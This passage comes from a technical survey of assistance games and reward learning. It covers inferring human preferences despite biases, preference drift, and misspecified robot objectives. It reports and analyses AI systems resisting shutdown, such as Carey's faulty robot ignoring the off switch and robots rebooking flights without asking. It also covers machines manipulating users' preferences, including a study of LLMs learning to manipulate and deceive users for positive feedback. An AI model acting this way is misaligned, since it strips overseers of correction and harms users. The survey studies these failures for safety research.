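A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that is almost as simple. If we negate the reward function and have the planner negate it again before it chooses, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer, but under this explanation the person wants the opposite.

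These results depend somewhat on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict them to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the three above, and their reasons are plausible. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate or wine, and people often disagree about what counts as rational. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that a robot can't use simplicity to decide whether to help someone or work against her.

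*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that data never change the relative odds of two hypotheses that make the same predictions. This matters a great deal to a robot that has to choose between serving a reward function and serving its negative, though not to someone who only wants predictions.

People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. A robot can't learn these assumptions from observation alone. David Hume similarly argued that facts about what is don't settle what ought to be.

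One possible assumption concerns how a person reasons. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that she will. These goals are opposites here, but calling is rational for either one. Someone who could see inside her head whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner would know which goal she had, but they would first have to know which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

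### Learning the errors from data

It would be more practical to assume that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, or that the robot knows what they want in some situations. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested both assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They also assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, because otherwise what the robot learned about her errors in one task would not apply to the next.

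Their robot uses a neural network as its model of the human planner. The network receives a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. Training can adjust the network to fit known rewards, adjust the rewards to fit a known network, or adjust both together. The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation by a smaller reward nearby. Each type also had a noisy version that made Boltzmann errors, for a total of twelve types of planner.

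In the version with known goals, the robot saw 7,000 demonstrations together with their rewards, learned the planner from them, and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. In the version without known goals, it first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour and then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the true reward an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The results below average their scores over the six noise-free and the six noisy people.

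| Method | Noise-free | Noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann errors | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learns errors from known goals | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learns errors starting from optimal behaviour | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal behaviour | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, mostly because they didn't need to know in advance whether the person was noisy. For the noise-free people, learning did no better than assuming they were optimal, even though five of the six were biased. Learning helped most when people were both noisy and biased. With noisy people who gave in to temptation, the robot that knew some of the goals scored about 98, compared with about 77 for one that assumed Boltzmann errors.

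Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. This is true for the noise-free people, where an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption scored 96, but not for the noisy ones, where the same planner scored 48. Better networks might remove the inaccuracy altogether, but the need for assumptions would remain.

When the robot had no known goals and skipped the initial training on optimal behaviour, its score dropped to about 3 percent. Yet it predicted people's actions better. With an optimal person in new grids, it was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the version with the initial training. It had found a combination of planner and rewards that fitted the behaviour well but was almost useless for working out what the person wanted, a failure that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows.

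These people were all simulated, and the grids were very similar. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks. A robot that learns how its owner errs when booking flights might therefore learn little about how she errs when choosing a medical treatment.

### What a wrong model of the errors costs

Any model of human error will be partly wrong, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the robot draws bad conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot with unlimited data, so its mistakes can come only from a faulty model. They ask whether the reward function the robot infers has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one.

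If the robot assumes that people are optimal, any deviation from optimality can mislead it. But if it uses the Boltzmann model, it still learns the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best actions most often in every situation and every other action at least occasionally, however she distributes her errors among the worse actions. Systematic biases can easily violate this condition, because a short-sighted person may choose the worse action most of the time. And if the robot also has to rank all the policies that aren't optimal, it can be wrong only about the amount of noise, $\beta$.

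None of the standard models is safe if the robot is wrong about the person's discount factor or about what she thinks her actions will lead to. For example, a person who discounts by a factor of 0.4 per step will take a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 one step later, because the later reward is worth only 0.8 to her when she chooses. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude from her choice that the later reward is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, before discounting.

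Another, more general reason is that a reward function can contain the equivalent of a loan, a bonus now that the person pays back with interest at the next step. If the interest matches her discount factor, the loan has no effect on her behaviour, so the robot can't tell whether her true reward function contains such loans. If the robot assumes the wrong discount factor, the loans no longer cancel out, and it mistakes them for real gains or losses.

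These results are strict because they require an exact match. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor would usually produce nearly correct policies. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) instead measure the size of the error. They assume that the data would determine $\theta$ uniquely if the model were correct, which rules out the ambiguity in the loan example.

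They first show that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small error in the robot's model of a person can lead to an enormous error in the inferred $\theta$. In their example, the robot sees a person choose one number between 0 and 1. She behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts, except that if her $\theta$ is below 0.001, she wildly overvalues a tiny interval around the number she chose. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly affects her behaviour overall. But it makes her choice overwhelming evidence that $\theta$ is below 0.001, which the robot misses because its model doesn't include the quirk.

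A quirk that coincides with the robot's data in this way would be an extraordinary piece of bad luck. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that evidence about $\theta$ has a single peak and falls away steadily on either side. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even more valuable to her must never make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the true parameter $\theta^*$ and the robot's estimate $\tilde{\theta}$ satisfy

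$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta}-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices, and $c$ measures how sharply her behaviour distinguishes between values of $\theta$. The bound applies to the squared distance, so the robot has to reduce $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to a quarter of its value to halve the guaranteed distance.

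The guarantee is reassuring because better models of people lead to a smaller bound on the error, but it is much less informative about how large the error is. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a person who discounts by 0.95 and a robot that assumes 0.99, their formula gives a bound of 640. A model that predicted all four actions with equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.39.

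Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the robot had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually shifted the robot's model of the players from near-optimal play towards how people really played, its estimate improved steadily, without any sudden failures. However, the robot had to infer only a single number, and the experimenters could check its estimate against the right answer, which nobody can do with an estimate of what someone wants from her life.

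Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that the robot's inferences were much worse when the biases were stronger. They simulated people with various biases in small random decision problems, with 64 possible reward parameters, and had the robot assume that these people made only Boltzmann errors. The robot's conclusions could be worse than its prior, in which case it would have done better not to watch at all. Their measure heavily penalizes a robot for being confident and wrong, which is probably right for assistance games, since a confident robot has little incentive to defer.

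In many cases, the robot could avoid this by knowing only the type of bias, not its strength. A robot that knew the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

With a correct model, the robot can sometimes learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars however much she values speed, so the robot learns almost nothing about that preference from watching her. A driver who plans only three steps ahead does the same if she cares little about speed, but goes off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. With four equally likely reward settings, the robot needs two bits to identify the right one. It gets about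 one bit from the short-sighted driver and less than a hundredth of a bit from the far-sighted one.

Boltzmann errors can be informative for a similar reason. A rational owner approves every flight change worth more than zero, so her approvals don't show how much each is worth. A noisily rational owner with $\beta = 4$ approves a change worth 1 about 56 percent of the time and a change worth 8 about 88 percent. If the robot knows $\beta$ and sees enough of her decisions, it can work out the values from these frequencies. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decision problems a Boltzmann person's behaviour completely reveals her reward function, while a rational person's reveals nothing about it.

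In the random decision problems, every type of bias except one modelled on loss aversion could, at its best strength, make the robot's inferences better than a rational person's behaviour did. Many other strengths made inference harder. The result shows that a robot can learn preferences from people who aren't rational, and that it can learn more from their errors than from rational behaviour if it has an accurate model of those errors. It doesn't show that irrationality helps in assistance games generally, because the people were simulated and the robot knew exactly how they erred.

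### Intervening and asking

A robot in an assistance game can shape the situations in which the human acts, as well as watch her. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study a robot that does this, for instance by deciding which doors in a maze to unlock. Her route through one maze may fit several destinations, and the robot can choose the next maze to tell them apart. It learns the reward function much faster than a passive observer, but it still has to assume that she either is optimal or makes Boltzmann errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments allow a robot to apply what it has learned in new ones, even if it hasn't completely identified the reward function. Such variety helps to distinguish reward functions,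 but it separates preferences from errors only if the person errs in the same way throughout.

Recent work also relaxes the assumption that people's errors follow a fixed pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods treat human behaviour as unchanging, although people often get better at a task while the robot is watching. It infers the preferences of someone who is still learning, under weaker assumptions than noisy rationality. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers people with confirmation bias, who learn more from good results than from bad ones. A passive observer can't distinguish such a person from an unbiased one in an environment with differently scaled rewards, so the paper uses active intervention. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours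 is better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) keeps the training method's assumptions about how people make these judgements and instead tries to get people to conform to them.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) allows for people who are careful about some aspects of a task and careless about others. If an owner shows her robot how to carry a cup and pays no attention to how close it comes to her laptop, the robot can't tell whether she doesn't mind or just wasn't thinking about it. The robot therefore explains in plain language what it believes she wants, and she gives further demonstrations to correct it. This lets the robot rely on an assumption that is easier to believe than noisy rationality, which is that people usually object when someone describes their wishes wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because a person's policy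 covers what she says as well as what she does, and her corrections could in principle be mistakes too.

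## Must human preferences stay fixed?

CIRL assumes that the reward parameter $\theta$ keeps the same value for the whole game. What a person did yesterday is therefore evidence about what she wants today, and the robot can raise its score only by serving her better, because nothing it does can change $\theta$. If her preferences drift on their own, the robot has to discount some of its old evidence, but much of the theory still applies. If the robot can change her preferences, it is no longer clear what serving her means.

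Some apparent changes in preference are compatible with a fixed $\theta$. A person who wants coffee in the morning and wine in the evening has one set of preferences that depends on the time of day. A person who refuses a second breakfast may just be full. Carroll and colleagues think that satiation and new beliefs generally shouldn't count as changes in someone's reward function. But they point out that current methods for learning rewards can't reliably separate these effects from a real change in what the person values.

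### Preferences that change by themselves

Preference drift can make a robot more willing to defer. Suppose the robot in the flight example has watched its owner for years and puts the probability that she wants the earlier flight at 0.99. If her preferences never change, its incentive to defer is only 0.08. If there is instead a 0.1 probability that her preference has reversed since her last trip, the robot's probability falls to 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892, and its incentive to defer rises to 8 × 0.108, or about 0.86. It will now ask her even if she answers wrongly 19 percent of the time, whereas without drift it would have stopped asking at 2 percent. However long it watches her, it can never be more than 90 percent sure of what she wants at the start of a trip.

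A robot that wrongly assumes fixed preferences stays at 0.99. If its owner errs one time in twenty, the robot rebooks without asking, which leaves her about 0.64 worse off per trip on average than if it had asked.

In this example the robot knows how often its owner's preferences change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop that assumption. Their game lasts $T$ rounds, and before it starts, an imaginary opponent chooses a preference $\theta^{(t)}$ for every round, following any pattern or none. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant learns the size of the reward, but not what its other responses would have earned.

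For example, an owner wants coffee, tea or juice each morning, and can tell her assistant only by putting out a mug or a glass. The reward is 1 if the assistant brings the right drink and 0 otherwise. A human policy $\pi_H$ maps each drink to a signal, and an assistant policy $\pi_A$ maps each signal to a drink. Two signals can't distinguish three drinks, so even the best pair of policies sometimes fails. If she wants coffee on 50 mornings out of 100, tea on 30 and juice on 20, they do best with fixed policies by letting the mug mean coffee and the glass mean tea, which earns a total reward of 80 over the 100 mornings.

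Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure performance against this best fixed pair. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, they define the $\alpha$-approximate assistance regret as

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

The maximum is the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, chosen with full knowledge of the preferences that came up. Regret is $\alpha$ times this maximum minus the players' actual total reward. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the players' average reward eventually reaches at least $\alpha$ times that of the best pair. This benchmark is fair even if the owner's preferences change every morning, because her fixed policy can still send a different signal for each preference.

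Their main theorem gives learning algorithms for both players with $\alpha = 1-1/e$, or about 0.632, and regret over $T$ rounds that grows like $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If constants are ignored too, the total regret after 10,000 rounds is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and halving that average takes sixteen times as many rounds.

The algorithms have to solve a computational problem and a coordination problem. The computational problem is that there can be too many policy pairs to search. The breakfast game has only 72, but a game with 20 preferences and 10 actions for each player has $10^{30}$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching them all by treating the assistant's policy as a list of action pairs, such as (mug, coffee) and (glass, tea). The human picks the pair that best suits her current preference, so the list is worth as much as that pair. Adding a pair to a list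 raises its value by at most as much as adding the same pair to a shorter list made up of some of its pairs. This property, called submodularity, lets fast algorithms find a list worth at least $1-1/e$ times as much as the best one.

The two players have trouble coordinating because they learn separately. In the proof, the human runs an algorithm that uses her past preferences to work out a plan for both players, and she follows her half. The assistant can't see its half, so it learns by trial and error which response to each human action earns the most. It needs time to catch up whenever she changes the plan, so her algorithm changes it only about $\sqrt{T}$ times. An assistant that has to keep up with $p$ successive plans loses about $\sqrt{Tp}$ in total, and substituting $\sqrt{T}$ for $p$ gives the rate of $T^{3/4}$.

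The players can reduce this to about $\sqrt{T}$ if they share a code before the game starts. They agree on a random string of human actions that announces a new plan, and on a way to encode the assistant's new policy in further actions. For 10,000 rounds of the breakfast game, the announcement takes 27 mornings and the policy another 4. During those 31 mornings the mugs and glasses don't indicate what the owner wants to drink, but afterwards the assistant knows its new policy exactly. The chance that her ordinary signals match the announcement is below one in 10,000. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors, and nobody yet knows whether players without a shared code can match it.

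They also can't improve the factor $1-1/e$ with any fast algorithm unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists consider this very unlikely. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, where the task is to choose $k$ sets that together contain as many elements as possible. In the corresponding game, each element is a preference, each set is an assistant action that satisfies the preferences it contains, and the human has $k$ signals. Finding good policies then means choosing the $k$ assistant actions that together satisfy the most preferences. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction $1-1/e$ of the best coverage is NP-hard. The problem is this hard even when preferences come from a known distribution that never changes, so the missing 37 percent comes from requiring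 a fast algorithm, not from changing preferences.

The guarantee can be weak. In the 100 mornings above, it comes to about 50.6 (0.632 × 80), hardly more than the 50 that an assistant would earn by always making coffee. The regret bounds are also of little use for short games. Even if the unspecified constant in the $T^{3/4}$ bound were 1, the bound for the breakfast game would exceed the total reward available in 10,000 mornings (more than 27 years).

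The theorem also adds assumptions that CIRL doesn't make. The human has to follow a particular learning algorithm, which is a strong assumption about ordinary people. The assistant receives a correct reward after every round, whereas a CIRL robot has to infer rewards from the human's behaviour. The assistant's actions in one round also don't change the state of the world in later rounds.

### Preferences that react to the players

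So far the opponent has had to choose all the preferences in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if it can instead choose each one after seeing how the players have behaved, it can make their regret grow in proportion to $T$, whatever learning algorithm they use.

Suppose the opponent in the breakfast game knows the players' algorithms and everything that has happened so far, but not how their random choices will turn out today. For the assistant to have a better than even chance of bringing coffee when the owner wants it, it must respond to at least one signal with coffee more than half the time. The same is true of tea, which needs a different signal because the assistant can't bring two different drinks more than half the time each in response to the same signal. If coffee and tea each have a signal, none is left for juice, and the assistant brings juice at most half the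 time whichever signal the owner chooses. So every morning there is at least one drink that the assistant will get right with probability one half or less, and the opponent makes the owner want that one.

The players therefore earn at most $T/2$ on average. One of the three drinks comes up on at most a third of the mornings, so a fixed pair of policies that ignores it would have earned at least $2T/3$. The regret is at least $2T/3 - T/2 = T/6$, or 100 over 600 mornings. More generally, with $N$ preferences and $N-1$ signals, it is at least $(N-2)T/2N$.

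These figures are for exact regret, with $\alpha = 1$. With three drinks, they don't rule out the weaker guarantee, with $\alpha = 1-1/e$, because $(1-1/e) \times 2/3 \approx 0.42$, which is below one half. But with five drinks and four signals, the best fixed pair earns at least $4T/5$, and $(1-1/e) \times 4T/5 \approx 0.506T$. The players still earn at most $0.5T$, so even the approximate regret grows in proportion to $T$, though slowly.

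This worst-case opponent changes the owner's preferences to make the assistant fail, whereas a persuasive assistant would change them to make itself succeed. If the assistant could get her to want coffee every morning, it would always bring the right drink. Its regret would be zero, because regret compares its reward with the best possible reward for the preferences she ended up having. Low assistance regret therefore can't show that an assistant has left someone's preferences alone.

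### Preferences that the machine changes

The same problem arises in the off-switch game. Suppose that the robot in the original flight example can first send its owner articles about the pleasures of arriving early. After reading them, she values the earlier flight at +4, whatever she wanted before. If the robot asks her without sending the articles, the expected value is 3. If it sends them first, she always approves, and the result is worth 4 by her new preferences. The expected value by her original preferences is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1, the same as if the robot had rebooked without asking. She still has a working off switch, but the robot can no longer learn anything from her decision about what she originally wanted.

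Russell's 2019 slides list "plastic/adaptive preferences" among the features of real people. His 2020 lecture slides apply the idea to social media, describing maximizing clicks as learning what people want, but also as "modifying people to be more predictable". He uses the example to argue against machines with fixed objectives. But the flight robot has no fixed objective of its own and is designed only to satisfy its owner's preferences, and it still gains by changing her mind if her later preferences count.

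Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has these parts:

- a set of world states $s$;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters $\theta$;
- a set of actions $a$ for the machine;
- a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, which gives the probabilities of the next state and the next reward parameter;
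- a reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ for each $\theta$.

In a DR-MDP, unlike in CIRL, $\theta$ appears in the transition function, so the machine's actions can change it. Carroll and colleagues call $\theta$ the person's cognitive state, because beliefs and emotions, as well as preferences, affect how people judge things. Any step can be evaluated under any $\theta$, including one the person did not have at that step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every $\theta$ the person could come to have.

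In one example, a machine can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The two versions of Bob judge each step as follows.

| Machine's action | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Influence him | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he were to become a believer, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing. Over ten steps, natural Bob would give a total of 100 to a machine that did nothing and −1,000 to one that always influenced him. Influenced Bob would give the same machines −1,000 and 1,000 respectively. Each version of Bob therefore has a clear best policy, which is the opposite of the other's.

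Suppose the machine maximizes the sum of Bob's judgements of each step, made at the time of that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. If the machine starts with natural Bob and does nothing for ten steps, the total is 100. If it influences him, the reward is $-100$ at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. In general, influencing him gives a higher total if $-100 + 100(H-1) > 10H$, where $H$ is the number of steps that the machine plans ahead. This holds when $H$ is at least 3.

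A larger initial penalty only delays the result. If natural Bob gave the first exposure a reward of −10,000, then after 113 steps influencing him would yield more total reward than leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person with two possible reward functions, when the world is predictable and the change is permanent. If the person's long-run average real-time reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

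A shorter planning horizon removes the incentive for influence that takes a long time to pay off, but not for influence that works at once. A recommender system that plans only one step ahead may serve clickbait, because people click on it now and the system ignores how disillusioned they become later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

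### Training on people's feedback

A machine can gain from influencing a person even more easily if only the person's final judgement counts. In a one-step example, if the machine does nothing, Bob stays natural and scores the step at 10. If it influences him, he becomes a believer and, looking back, scores the step at 100. His original objection has no effect on the score.

Carroll and colleagues compare this to the standard training of language models on human feedback, in which people judge responses after reading them. A response can then score well because it flatters readers, sounds authoritative or hides information from them. The comparison is a simplification, and they also compare the same training method to one that looks only one step ahead. Recommender systems that count clicks as they happen are closer to real-time reward.

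*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in an experiment that training language models to get positive feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up, can reward them for influencing those users. As their reward rose, the models could develop manipulative strategies aimed at particular users. Some encouraged users' self-destructive tendencies, while others steered users away from actions that would have led to negative feedback. Standard evaluations sometimes failed to detect the manipulation.

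The researchers gave the models a private scratchpad for their reasoning and found some signs of strategic manipulation in it. More often, the reasoning was distorted to justify whatever behaviour the training had rewarded. So feedback training can produce influence that looks like planned manipulation even when the reasoning shows little sign of a plan. The experiment is good evidence of a bad incentive but weaker evidence about lasting changes in preferences, because a thumbs-up records only what a user approves of at that moment.

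Personalization may make the problem worse, because a system that accurately infers someone's preferences also learns what would persuade her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalized models but warns that they could gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering", since the system would appear to be serving wishes it had created. This prediction concerns long interactions, which are much harder to study than a single rating.

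### Which preferences should the machine serve?

One remedy is to score the machine by the preferences the person had at the start, but the result depends on what those preferences were. If Bob starts in his natural state, the machine leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns his preferences, it keeps him one, and draws him back in if he loses interest. Learning his preferences again from time to time may not help, because once influenced, Bob would ask for more of the same.

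Scoring by initial preferences can also undermine the off switch. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food anyway. An assistant that serves her initial preferences has to treat this change of mind as a mistake. In the flight example, let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the owner's preference has reversed since the robot learned it. If she now decides perfectly by her new preferences, her answer is wrong by her old ones with probability $\varepsilon$. The incentive to defer is therefore $2-5\varepsilon$, the same as if she were making errors, and the robot bypasses her once $\varepsilon$ is above 0.4. A robot that serves her current preferences has no such reason to bypass her, though it may have a reason to persuade her.

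An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can still change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of becoming a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to write, but he would hate living as a poet. By his initial preferences, the assistant should turn him into a poet and keep him writing, even though he would then rate each further step at −10.

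Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for the machine. The table shows what each recommends for Bob and for Derek. It assumes that Bob starts in his natural state, with a machine that plans at least three steps ahead, and that Derek starts out wanting to be a poet.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Influence | Leave alone |
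| Final | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have become without the machine | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the machine may not alter how his preferences develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence |
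| Privileged | One version that the designers consider correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Carroll and colleagues consider influence undesirable in both cases but accept that readers may disagree. Derek does want to be a poet, after all, and many people value achievements that don't make them happy.

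Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, because they are very cautious. In another example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she is glad of it once she has more energy. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same numbers as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other machine to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the numbers can recommend both.

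Critics can reply that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, such as how the preferences change or whether the person wants to have different ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express judgements about moving from one set of preferences to another, and suggest adding such judgements. This would help if people had stable views about which influences are legitimate, but a machine that can change someone's preferences may be able to change those views too.

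A defender of real-time reward could instead accept that the machine should influence Bob if the numbers are right, since he ends up far more satisfied. This argument depends on two assumptions that philosophers dispute. The first is that the two versions of Bob can be compared on a common scale, so that 100 for one outweighs −100 for the other over enough steps. The second is that a person's welfare is the sum of how well each moment goes.

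If $\theta$ is moved into the world state, so that one large reward function covers every version of the person, someone still has to decide which version's judgement determines the reward at each step. Using the current version just brings back real-time reward. Once designers have chosen an objective, they can always turn a DR-MDP into an ordinary Markov decision process by including the whole history in the state, but this doesn't determine which preferences the machine should serve. Making the machine more uncertain about $\theta$ doesn't help either, because the conflict between the two Bobs remains even when it knows both reward functions exactly.

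ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing between versions of the person. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ meets this condition if every version the person could become considers it at least as good as having the machine do nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

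Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows teaching or therapy that changes someone, provided she would approve of it both before and after. It also requires the machine to know every reward function she could come to have and what would happen if it did nothing. "Doing nothing" is hard to define for something like a news feed.

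For Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes, because the natural Bob and the tired Diana object to every other policy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when this happens, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

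## What if the robot's objective or its prior is wrong?

Even after designers settle whose preferences a robot should serve, they can build in the wrong ones by mistake. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the robot's payoff is the human's and that its prior gives some probability to the truth. People need an off switch most when something has gone wrong inside the robot, so it matters how the robot's incentive to defer changes when either assumption fails.

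### A payoff that isn't quite the human's

Let $V_a$ be what the action is worth to the robot, while a rational human still decides by $U_a$. The incentive to defer becomes

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[V_a \mid U_a \ge 0]\Pr(U_a \ge 0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-V_a \mid U_a < 0]\Pr(U_a < 0)\,\}.$$

The robot defers even if its payoff differs from the human's, as long as, by its own payoff, the actions she would allow are good on average and the actions she would stop are bad.

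Suppose an airline supplies the robot in the original flight example and adds a bonus of $c$ to the robot's payoff for every change it makes. The changes its owner would stop come up a quarter of the time and are now worth $c-8$ to the robot instead of −8, so $\Delta = 0.25(8-c) = 2-c/4$. A bonus of 2 reduces the incentive to ask from 2 to 1.5, and the robot still asks her. With a bonus above 8, the robot gains from every change, including those she would stop. It may still be unsure what she wants, but it would prefer to make the change whatever her answer.

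### A prior that leaves out the truth

Now suppose the robot's payoff is exactly the owner's, but its designers assumed that everybody likes to arrive earlier. The robot considers the change equally likely to be worth +1 or +7, and gives no probability to its being harmful. In fact the owner has arranged to meet someone on the original flight, so the change is worth −8.

The robot thinks none of its changes would do harm, so it sees no harm for her to prevent. $\Delta$ is therefore the smaller of 4 and 0, which is 0, and the robot is indifferent between asking and acting. If it thinks she refuses good changes with probability $\varepsilon$, then $\Delta = -4\varepsilon$, so any chance of such an error makes it rebook without asking.

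Asking wouldn't help much anyway if the robot could still rebook afterwards. Suppose it models her as a Boltzmann human with $\beta = 4$, who refuses a +1 change 44 percent of the time and a +7 change 15 percent of the time. When she presses the switch, its estimate of the change's value falls from 4 to about 2.5. Further presses lower the estimate, but never below 1, because the prior includes only positive values. So the robot always concludes that she is mistakenly refusing a change she would like.

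A robot that gives even a little probability to the truth behaves very differently. Suppose it puts 0.99 on +4 and 0.01 on the true value, −8. If her errors are independent, each press multiplies the odds of −8 by about 3.3, and after four presses in a row the robot expects the change to do harm.

### Programming errors

Carey (2017) builds this kind of mistake into small decision problems in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. At each step the human, who knows $\theta$, recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to take it. The robot infers $\theta$ from her recommendations, assuming that she recommends the best action more than 99 percent of the time.

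In these problems $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and values the risky action at $2+52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54, so it prefers the risky action whatever $\theta$ is. The human's recommendations can only inform it about $\theta$, so they can't change its choice. The faulty robot causes the loss of 50 in 5 percent of games, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. Even with the best possible outcome in every other game, the average is −1.05, and the human would do better to leave the robot off.

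Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use after the robot has chosen the risky action. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores her. If the programmers instead force the robot to shut down on command, she can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. She then gets 1 from a correct robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

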